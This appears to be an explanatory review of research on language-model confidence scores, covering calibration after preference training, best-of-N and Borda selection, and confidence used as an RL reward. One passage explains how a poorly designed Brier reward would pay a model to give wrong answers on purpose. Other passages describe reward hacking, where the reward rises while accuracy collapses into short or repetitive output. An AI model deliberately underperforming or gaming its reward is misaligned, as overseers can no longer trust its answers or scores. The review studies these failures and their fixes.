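| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little more.

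An instruct model has usually gone through several kinds of training, so this table can't show which kind is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned only to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, was much less well calibrated. This suggests that the preference stage is responsible, though the evidence comes from a single model family.

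Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work. Reward models tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, and training on preferences can concentrate probability on a favoured answer at the expense of others that might be right. The damage to calibration isn't automatic, though. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B overconfident by rewarding it for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Calibration got slightly worse, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

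### Calibration at the level of meaning

Single-letter answers are convenient but unusual. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either one understates the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore drew 50 samples per question and grouped those that gave the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was right.

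In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning their samples agreed more than their accuracy justified.

Writing out reasoning also broke calibration, though the direction of the error varied. Base models became underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples still disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this setting because a model that needs to reason can't tell beforehand what it will answer.

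This kind of confidence is the share of samples that give a particular final answer, so choosing the answer with the highest confidence is the same as majority voting. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the leading answer is wrong on 30% of the questions where it has 70% of the samples.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training made Qwen3-8B more overconfident on AIME problems, even as its reasoning improved. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

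(The paper defines token-based confidence as the probability of the whole output. Long solutions could hardly average 0.88 on that measure, so the plotted figure is probably a length-adjusted or stated confidence.)

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this training drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct output, but the reward only allows this collapse and doesn't require it. A model that spreads its probability over a hundred correct solutions gets exactly the same reward as one that always writes the same correct solution.

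### When overconfidence changes the winner

Preference training doesn't necessarily make confidence scores worse for selection, because overconfidence alone can't change which answer scores highest. If three answers to a question score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and training inflates these to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, the third answer still scores highest. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order of the answers to each question, even if the rescaling differs from one question to the next.

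With single-letter answers on MMLU, best-of-N selection by summed log-probability returns the most probable letter once N is large enough. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy by taking that letter, so their results give the accuracy that selection would reach with unlimited samples. That accuracy improved for all six models while calibration got worse. The benefit of sampling shrinks, however, because an overconfident model already gives its most probable letter on most single tries.

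People often describe an overconfident model as behaving as if its temperature had been lowered. That change is a harmless rescaling for single-token answers, but it is less safe for longer ones. Zenn and Geiping prove that lowering the token-level temperature generally isn't equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole outputs to a power.

Here is a small example. A model starts its answer with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, there are two possible next tokens, each at 0.5. After B, there is one at 0.48 and four others at 0.13 each. Compare the most probable answer starting with B with either of the two starting with A:

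| | Original probability | Whole-output probabilities squared and rescaled | Token temperature of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer starting with A | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Best answer starting with B | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.387 |

Squaring the probabilities of whole outputs keeps A's answer ahead. Lowering the temperature also squares each token's probability, but it rescales the probabilities at every step. After A, the two options are equal and stay at 0.5. After B, the other tokens are all much less likely than the leading one, so its probability rises from 0.48 to 0.77, and B's answer overtakes A's. In general, this rescaling divides each output's probability by the product of the rescaling factors along its path, and these factors differ between outputs.

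Many systems avoid this problem at sampling time by computing scores from the unadjusted probabilities, as vLLM does by default. But that doesn't help if training has sharpened the token distributions. Zhou and colleagues point out that a uniform change of temperature doesn't affect how the average logit gap ranks answers, because it divides every gap by the same number.

Preference training can also reorder answers more directly. The standard form of RLHF maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the ideal solution to that problem has a simple form:

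$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\log p_0(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before preference training, $\pi$ is the model after it, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the old summed log-probability plus $r/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 adds 5 nats, enough to overturn a lead of more than 100 to 1 under the original model.

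After preference training, the model ranks answers better than the base model did if the judges preferred correct answers, and worse if they preferred confident or polished ones. In either case, selecting by log-probability now partly means selecting by the reward again, including its mistakes. Real training only approximates this solution, but I see no reason to expect the approximation to remove the effect.

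Scores can also become too close together to be useful. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This doesn't affect selection if the scores keep their order and the computer stores enough digits, but when scores tie, selection among the tied answers is random. Ties are mostly a danger when the model states its confidence in words or round numbers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), stated confidence often clusters on a few values even after training meant to improve it.

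Finally, training can lower coverage by removing correct answers from the pool. If it cuts the share of correct samples from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct falls from 81% to 15%. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found is indirect evidence of such a loss. It means that samples agree too much, but it doesn't show how often the answers that disappeared were correct.

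### Evidence that post-training can help

Zenn and Geiping's results count against the idea that preference training ruins these scores. Across the answers in a dataset, log-probability and correctness were mostly positively correlated for post-trained models, while the correlations for base models varied more. The difference was largest on IFEval, where base models had negative correlations, often strongly negative, and post-trained models had small positive ones. The RLHF formula predicts roughly this pattern if the training rewarded following instructions.

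But this advantage concerns answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlations centred on zero for both the base and the post-trained models. The best available comparison therefore suggests that, outside mathematics, the base models had little ability to rank answers to the same question, and it doesn't show that post-training destroyed that ability.

### Attempts to restore calibration

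The obvious fix is to reward calibration during training. Most such methods have the model state its confidence after answering, and reward both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.3 has an expected reward of −0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero, it gets 0, the best possible score.

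Adding one point for a correct answer removes the incentive. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which always increases with $p$, so it pays both to try and to be honest. In the example, trying is worth 0.09 and giving up is worth 0. If the Brier penalty counts for more than the point for correctness, however, the incentive to give up returns on hard questions.

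Even a sound reward may reduce accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary training on checkable answers with two methods that mix calibration into the same objective. Both methods reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy. They argue that lowering an overconfident model's average confidence means moving probability away from high-confidence outputs, which are more likely to be correct. Their proof assumes that confidence and correctness are positively correlated among the outputs for a single prompt. Without this within-question ranking, the conflict between calibration and accuracy disappears.

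DCPO gives separate rewards to the reasoning and to the stated confidence, so that neither interferes with the other. On five mathematics benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary training.

It is much less clear that this would improve selection. DCPO trains the stated confidence partly towards the average accuracy of a group of answers to the same question. Ma and colleagues chose this average because it is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label, and it is useful for telling users how far to trust the model on a question. But the average is the same for every answer in the group, so a model that matched it perfectly would give them all the same confidence, like the useless score in the easy-and-hard example. Only the other part of DCPO's target, whether each answer is correct, could teach the model to tell them apart.

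Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True). Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. If this lowered the confidence of every answer to a question by the same amount, the same answer would still be selected, so better calibration does not guarantee better selection.

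Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can help as well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a method called CalibSFT, which reduced calibration error on AIME 2026 problems from about 23 to 11 percentage points in one comparison. When combined with DCPO, it also raised the rank correlation across mathematics datasets between a model's average confidence and its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.98. A high correlation is useful for judging which kinds of problem a model can handle, but it is an even weaker test for selection than calibration across questions, since a model could reach a correlation of 1 while giving every answer in a dataset the same confidence.

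## Measured accuracy as the number of samples grows

If a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong answer to the same question more than half the time, a second sample helps. But this is weak evidence about whether a 64th sample helps. Testing that requires drawing the samples, picking the most confident one at several values of N, the number of samples, and counting how often it is right.

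Few researchers have measured how accuracy changes as the number of samples, N, grows, and their results are easy to misread. Accuracy can fall as N grows, as it does on the second half of a Goodhart curve. It can level off, in which case the extra samples waste compute but don't reduce accuracy. Or it can keep rising but stay below the accuracy of majority voting, which is a reason to prefer voting but not evidence that extra samples reduce accuracy.

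### Up to 64 samples from one model

The most detailed measurements come from Kang and colleagues. They drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, and picked the top-scoring answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They first tested on LiveBench-Math, whose problems came out after the model, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 samples when they picked answers by self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 when they used average log-probability, negative entropy or either of two related scores.

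They then compared selection rules on four benchmarks, including the MATH test set of competition problems and CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short Python programs:

| Benchmark | One sample | Average log-probability | Self-certainty | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, N = 8 → 32 | 17.7% | 20.4% → 18.3% | 20.9% → 22.0% | 22.5% → 26.3% |
| GSM8K, N = 8 → 64 | 82.1% | 87.0% → 87.8% | 87.3% → 88.9% | 89.4% → 91.0% |
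| MATH, N = 8 → 64 | 49.1% | 53.3% → 52.0% | 54.6% → 56.7% | 58.6% → 63.4% |
| CRUXEval-O, N = 8 → 64 | 42.9% | 44.7% → 45.1% | 45.4% → 45.8% | 47.6% → 50.4% |

(Kang and colleagues left average log-probability out of this comparison in an earlier version of the paper and added it for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The other columns are the same in both.)

Selecting by average log-probability produced a Goodhart curve on two of the four benchmarks. On MATH, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points between one sample and eight, then fell by 1.4 points by 64 samples. On LiveBench-Math, it rose by 2.8 points, then fell by 2.1 points by 32 samples. Selection still beat a single sample in both cases, so drawing too many samples removed part of the gain.

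The tables have no error bars, but the fall in accuracy on MATH is probably real. If the answers chosen at N = 8 and N = 64 differed in correctness on a fifth of the 5,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.6 points in one trial, and averaging five trials can only reduce it. LiveBench-Math is much smaller, so the fall there is less certain.

With 8 samples, the chosen answer is at around the 89th percentile of a question's scores, and with 64 it is at around the 98th. So on MATH, the answers in the top few percent by average log-probability must be right less often than those slightly further down. Kang and colleagues had filtered out outputs without a final answer, so those can't be the cause. The cause may be long or repetitive solutions that still end in an answer, but the researchers didn't test that.

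Accuracy with self-certainty selection rose on all four benchmarks, though with diminishing returns. On MATH, the first three doublings of N added 5.5 points and the next three added 2.1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 18.1% with one sample to 21.2% with eight and 21.9% with 64. At the same sample counts, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger model specialised in code, scored 52.1%, 54.7% and 55.4%.

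On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty held up better than a trained reward model. When Kang and colleagues chose answers with the reward model, accuracy was 42.0% at N = 8 and 39.6% at N = 64, both below the 42.9% of a single sample. The same reward model did better than self-certainty on GSM8K, so neither kind of score is safer on every benchmark.

None of this rules out a later fall for self-certainty, because the turning point n* can lie far beyond 64 samples.

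### Why averaging confidence by answer fails

The steepest decline in Kang and colleagues' study came from a different rule, which grouped the samples by final answer, averaged the self-certainty within each group, and returned the answer with the highest average. On MATH, this rule was right 46.92% of the time with eight samples and 32.94% with 64. Both results were worse than using a single sample, which was right about 49% of the time.

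Choosing the most confident answer fails because it favours answers that appear only once. An answer sampled 30 times has an average score close to its typical score, while an answer sampled once can be chosen because of a single unusually high score. Larger batches contain more of these one-off answers, and most of them are wrong.

Suppose that half of a model's samples are correct and that the rest all give different wrong answers. Suppose also that confidence scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, but correct samples score half a standard deviation higher on average. With four correct samples and four wrong ones, the correct answer has the highest average confidence about 27% of the time. With 32 of each, this happens about once in 10,000 times. Yet the most confident of those 64 samples would be correct about 77% of the time, and voting would always select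 the correct answer.

So this decline is evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show that the highest self-certainty scores are misleading. When Kang and colleagues used the same scores to pick the top sample on the real MATH problems, accuracy was 56.70% at N = 64. The two reported points for averaging also show no initial rise, so they don't form a Goodhart curve.

Summing each answer's scores instead of averaging them gave 59.06% accuracy with eight samples and 63.51% with 64, almost exactly the same as voting. Nearly all self-certainty scores lay between 10 and 20, so an answer's total depended mostly on how many samples gave that answer.

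### Borda voting

Kang and colleagues got their best results by mixing confidence with voting. In their version of Borda voting, named after a method for counting ranked ballots, the samples are ranked from most to least confident. A sample with rank $r$ then adds this weight to its final answer:

$$(N-r+1)^p$$

The answer with the largest total wins. At $p=0$ every sample counts equally, which is majority voting. As $p$ grows, the most confident samples count for more, until the single most confident sample determines the answer.

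In one of their examples, this beats both extremes. A glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16, so the total is $64. Six samples, from most to least confident, gave 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Voting returns 50, and taking the top score returns 12.5. With $p=1$ the weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 64 gets 9 points and the other two answers get 6 each. For these samples, the correct answer wins when $p$ is between about 0.5 and 2.5.

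The exponent $p$ gives a second way to vary the strength of selection, this time with N fixed. On MATH with 64 samples, Kang and colleagues report:

| Exponent p | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (majority voting) | 63.40% |
| 0.3 | 63.60% |
| 0.7 | 63.85% |
| 1.2 | 64.10% |
| 2.0 | 60.02% |
| Top score only | 56.70% |

Accuracy rises by 0.7 points as the weight on confidence increases slightly, then falls by 7.4 points by the time confidence alone determines the selected answer.

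The accuracy of 60.02% reported for $p=2.0$ looks wrong. Kang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against $p$ for this experiment, up to $p=2.0$, and 60.02% wouldn't fit on the vertical axis, which runs only from about 62.8% to 64.0%. The weights also change little between $p=1.2$ and $p=2.0$, with the top sample's share of the total rising from 3.4% to 4.6%, so a four-point drop in accuracy would be odd. But their average across all the benchmarks at $p=2.0$ does include 60.02%, so any mistake came before they computed that average.

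If the plot is right, nearly all of the fall happens at larger, untested exponents. That untested range is wide, because the top sample doesn't get half of the total weight until $p$ is about 44. The overall rise and fall doesn't depend on the disputed number, since 56.70% comes from picking the top score.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models and four times as many samples. They applied three rules to 256 samples per question from their five reasoning models. Average accuracy on the AIME and GPQA Diamond questions was 78.71% with majority voting, 79.63% with Borda-style weights at $p=1.2$, and 73.85% with the top score alone.

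A curve of accuracy against $p$ doesn't show how accuracy changes with N, though. Raising $p$ gives confidence more influence but also discards votes, and losing the votes could explain much of the fall in accuracy. Choosing the answer with the top score can be far less accurate than voting at N = 64 and still be more accurate than it was at N = 8, as happened with self-certainty.

The best value of $p$ also grew with N, from 0.5 at eight samples to 1.2 at 64. Kang and colleagues conclude that self-certainty needs more influence in larger batches. If larger batches made confident answers less trustworthy, we might expect the best $p$ to shrink instead.

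A simpler possible explanation is that unequal weights make a vote noisier, as if there were fewer voters, and this does less harm in a larger batch. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $p=1.2$ reduces 64 votes to the equivalent of about 45, and eight votes to about six. A vote among 45 is still quite stable, unlike a vote among six, so a larger batch can use a higher exponent even if its scores are no more informative. The differences at N = 8 were also tiny, with accuracies at $p=0.3$, 0.5 and 0.7 within 0.04 points of each other.

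The growth in the best $p$ is also weak evidence about the very top scores. At $p=1.2$, the most confident 27% of samples hold about half of the total weight, whatever N is. The result suggests that self-certainty is informative across that broad group, but best-of-64 selection depends on the single highest score.

With other confidence scores, accuracy may start to fall under weaker selection pressure. On the hardest MATH problems, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 1.2 increased accuracy from 38.90% to 39.43% with self-certainty but lowered it from 39.12% to 38.40% with negative entropy. This would fit the earlier levelling-off of entropy on LiveBench-Math. But the result comes from a single trial, and the 0.7-point drop is only about ten of the 1,324 problems.

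### Earlier tests of log-probability

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (December 2024), Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable answers are also its better ones. They used best-of-N selection, choosing the sampled answer with the highest summed log-probability. They call shifting a model towards its most probable answers "sharpening".

They drew up to 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from seven models: four small Phi models from Microsoft, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks were GSM8K, MATH, ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions), and college-level biology, physics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used at most 256 questions from each task and repeated the selection with ten random seeds.

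Choosing the most probable answer beat a single random sample in all 42 combinations of model and task. But sampling at temperature 1 often draws unlikely tokens, so some of the gain may have come from discarding answers that those tokens made worse. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, avoids this problem and generates only one answer.

The claim is much weaker when selection is compared with greedy decoding. Every model did better with selection on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that did better. This could be true even if selection had done better in only 7 of the 42 combinations of model and task, although Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy rose with N in many of them.

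Accuracy usually levelled off by about 10 or 20 samples, partly because the log-probability of the chosen answers did too. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above it. The last 40 samples therefore raise the top score by less than half as much as the first 10 did. Accuracy may stay flat between 20 and 50 samples only because selection has barely become stronger, so this is weak evidence that it would stay flat at 5,000.

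In some combinations, accuracy fell as N grew. Selection still beat a single sample in every combination, so accuracy in these cases seems to have risen and then partly fallen. One of the two reasons Huang and colleagues give is that a weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness, as with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This can't fully explain the falls, because an uninformative score would leave accuracy flat.

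The other reason is that the sum favors short outputs. On GSM8K, as the number of samples grew, the rule more often picked answers from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that skipped the reasoning, and these were more often wrong. The five-token refusal example showed the same length bias, but here the answers were complete and software would accept them.

Dividing by length generally gave larger gains, and so did majority voting. With 50 samples, nearly every question had at least one correct answer, so all of these rules left a lot of accuracy unclaimed. (On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, 50 tries will often include the right option by luck.)

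Huang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers for four combinations, and correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities. But the plots pool all the questions in a task. Zenn and Geiping later compared answers to the same prompt and found no link on average between log-probability and correctness, except on MATH-500.

### Reasoning models

Recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and there is much less evidence about them. Kang and colleagues tested one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medium-difficulty MATH problems in a single trial:

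| Rule | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample with an answer | 81.17% | 81.43% | 81.43% |
| Highest self-certainty | 83.29% | 83.73% | 84.08% |
| Majority voting | 83.64% | 86.47% | 87.62% |

Self-certainty solved nine more of the 1,131 problems with 64 samples than with 4. One trial isn't enough to tell whether that is a slow rise or a plateau. The trend relative to voting is much clearer. Self-certainty fell steadily further behind, from 0.4 points to 3.5, even though its own accuracy never dropped.

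Zhou and colleagues' comparison at N = 256 shows the same kind of loss. Choosing the top-scoring answer was 4.9 points less accurate than majority voting on average, and nearly 10 points less accurate on AIME 2025 (71.5% against 81.4%). They report the top-score rule at only this sample size, so its 73.85% average could be the end of a long rise, a plateau or a fall from a higher peak. They did vary N for majority voting, and its average accuracy had almost levelled off, with 78.27% at 32 samples, 78.63% at 128 and 78.71% at 256.

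A study of models that listen to audio comes closer to a curve, but only a short one. Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning*, asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about sound clips and drew between 3 and 16 samples for each. They call their score self-certainty, but its formula is the average log-probability. Between N = 3 and N = 16, accuracy changed by these amounts on average:

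| Rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | +1.32 points |
| Most confident answer | +1.11 points |
| Majority voting | +2.77 points |
| Borda voting | +3.50 points |

The most confident answer gained 1.11 points, but a random pick gained more, so the most confident answer did not improve relative to a random pick. Extra samples can't make a random pick more accurate, so something else must have changed. The likely reason is that Olvera and colleagues gave each sample in a batch its own temperature, so batches of different sizes used different mixes of temperatures.

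The samples were drawn at different temperatures, and low-temperature samples tend to have higher log-probabilities. The rule may therefore often have picked the answer drawn at the lowest temperature, in which case the results would show little about how confidence ranks answers drawn under the same settings.

### What nobody has plotted

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested selection by self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy on three models and five benchmarks. They used only 10 samples per question, so the results don't show what happens with larger numbers of samples. Their aim was to find out whether the scores respond to the logic of a solution. In one test, they computed the scores while blocking the model from seeing earlier reasoning steps, and the accuracy of the selected answers often changed little. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy went from 95.6%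 to 95.4%, although the choice of sample can't matter much when accuracy is that high.

Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mostly measure how fluent each step is. If so, drawing more samples would mainly help find a more fluent solution, and accuracy would stop improving once more fluent solutions were no longer more likely to be correct. They didn't test this by varying the number of samples.

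*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clear plateau for a different kind of score, which comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, choosing Qwen3-14B's answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time with both 16 and 32 samples. Coverage rose from 86.0% to 87.9%, so the extra samples contained new correct answers that selecting by probe score missed. Majority voting also barely improved, from 76.8% to 77.1%, so probe selection levelled off without becoming less accurate than the vote.

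*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports accuracy curves up to 512 samples, but its method filters samples by confidence and then takes a weighted vote.

No curve from 2025 or 2026 appears to go beyond 64 samples for the plain rule of returning the single most confident answer, for any type of model. The older Codex experiment, which ranked short Python functions by average log-probability, still found a gain over a single sample at 100 samples. No curve for self-certainty seems to keep the outputs without a final answer in the pool, where degenerate outputs would lower accuracy the most. Zhou and colleagues already have 1,024 stored responses per question from each of their five reasoning models, enough to plot both missing curves well past 64 samples without generating new text.

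## What the same scores do as training rewards

A confidence score can also be the reward in reinforcement learning, without anyone supplying correct answers. The model samples several answers to each question, a program scores each one by the model's own confidence, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model and a new batch of questions.

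These experiments help us understand best-of-N selection because training optimizes the same scores much harder than picking the most confident of 64 samples, which is about where the published curves for that method stop. However, training does this by changing the model and its probabilities, which selection leaves unchanged.

### How strong the pressure is

The strength of selection can be measured by how far the chosen answers diverge from the model's ordinary ones. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

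$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is the square of the distance $d$ that Gao and colleagues used for their Goodhart curves. It is about 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 8.2 nats at N = 10,000, so drawing 156 times as many samples adds only 5 nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound. Real outputs can repeat and tie, and once the same output wins every time, extra samples change nothing. An alternative bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) allows for this. If the winning output has probability $\varepsilon$, the bound is

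$$\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}$$

which levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the winner is a refusal with a probability of 1 in 1,000, for instance, the divergence can't exceed 6.9 nats, although the simple formula gives 8.2 at N = 10,000. For long answers that practically never repeat, the simple formula is close to exact.

Choosing the best of N samples also can't make any output more than N times as likely as before, because the model has to sample it first. Training has no such limit, because its effects compound. Suppose each round taught a model to reproduce its own best-of-8 winners exactly, using a scorer that never changed. After two rounds, a single answer would score as well as a best-of-64 winner from the original model, and after five rounds, as well as the best of 32,768. Real training takes dozens or hundreds of much smaller steps.

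I haven't found a direct comparison in nats. He et al. report a divergence of 0.057 for one of their runs, but it isn't clear whether that is per token or per response. For a long solution, the two could differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Early gains

The case for training on confidence comes largely from INTUITOR, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. It compares each answer's self-certainty with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, and trains the model towards the ones above average. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, with seven answers per problem, and compared the result with the same training using correct answers:

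| Benchmark | Before training | Self-certainty as reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain on mathematics that rewarding correct answers did, and a larger gain on code. Random rewards badly damaged the same model, so training with just any reward would not have produced these gains.

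Some of the improvement probably came from following the format better. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9% to 53% on MATH-500, but before training it often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The runs were also short, at 58 steps for these two models and 117 for larger ones.

### Longer runs rise and then fall

In March 2026, He and colleagues published a broader test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with five rewards. Four were confidence scores: self-certainty, average log-probability, negative token entropy and the probability of the whole output. The fifth rewarded an answer for matching the majority vote.

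Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly all settings. Changing the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples or the penalty for moving away from the original model mostly changed when accuracy began to fall. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Early on, the voting reward worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell, which is a Goodhart curve with training steps in place of N.

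Using whole-output probability as the reward led to very short answers, and using average log-probability or negative entropy led to repetition, as the length biases of these scores would suggest. Accuracy declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or voting.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures when they replaced self-certainty with other scores. Rewarding summed log-probability quickly shortened the responses, while rewarding average log-probability lengthened them. Both hurt accuracy. With negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up writing the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

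In June 2026, Jin and colleagues reported training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, using each of four confidence scores as the reward: self-certainty, average log-probability, negative entropy, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Between steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the score, and their measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. With real tests as the reward, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens and repetition barely changed.

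Here too, the early results looked good. Negative entropy reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, compared with 15.4% for training on real tests at step 100. Self-certainty peaked at about 15% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. But the early gains didn't help later training: the self-certainty model from step 50, trained further on real tests, reached 15.1%, about the same as training on tests from the start.

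The short responses are surprising for scores that average over tokens, since a long loop can also raise the average. In some longer runs, responses did grow to around 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. Self-certainty shortened the responses in this study, but INTUITOR's responses to mathematics problems generally got longer. The kind of bad output that training produces therefore depends on both the score's formula and which high-scoring outputs the model can easily learn to produce.

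### Self-certainty can collapse too

Self-certainty is not always a safe reward. INTUITOR succeeded by training the model towards its more self-certain answers. When its developers, Zhao and colleagues, instead adjusted the model's weights to increase self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They argue that INTUITOR avoids this because it uses self-certainty only to compare answers.

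That protection doesn't always last. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with INTUITOR's reward. Between steps 30 and 80, mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero.

One of their examples asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. At step 20, the model answered correctly, with a self-certainty of 93.74. By the last step, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then left 142 off its list of divisors and checked the faulty list several times. Its self-certainty was 101.60. (The two scores come from different versions of the model, so they don't show that the original model would have preferred the wrong answer.)

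The learning rate may explain part of the collapse. Lu and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$. Zhao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then deteriorated at this rate, but stayed stable at $1\times10^{-6}$. The damage also varied between runs. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, INTUITOR's accuracy fell only 7 percentage points from its peak.

Another reward, much closer to selection, gave one point to each of the two most self-certain answers out of eight and nothing to the rest. In a single run, accuracy peaked at 75.89% at step 20 and ended at 6.14%. This reward depended only on the order of the scores, so extreme score values can't be the whole explanation.

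Lu and colleagues got better results with a more selective version. They sorted each answer's tokens by self-certainty and compared answers at ten points along that ranking. One answer beat another if it won at eight or more of the points, and only answers that beat at least three quarters of the others earned a reward. The method also ignored answers shorter than 550 tokens. After 115 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.29% on 12 benchmarks, up from 39.18% before training, while INTUITOR's best checkpoint reached 43.46%. So confidence rewards don't have to collapse within 115 steps, but nobody knows how this version would do over 1,000.

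### One problem at a time

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Only 3 of the 25 runs changed whether the model's greedy answer was correct. In the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong.

The direction of the change seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was usually correct, which also determines the result of best-of-8 selection. In two of the three runs that changed, the top-scoring sample was mostly correct and the greedy answer went from wrong to right. In the third, the top-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer went from right to wrong.

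For the voting reward, He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer never changes and each update makes it more common, the model ends up always giving that answer. One sample from the trained model would return the same answer as a vote over unlimited samples from the original model. Voting is usually more accurate than a single sample, so this explains the rise in accuracy but not a total collapse.

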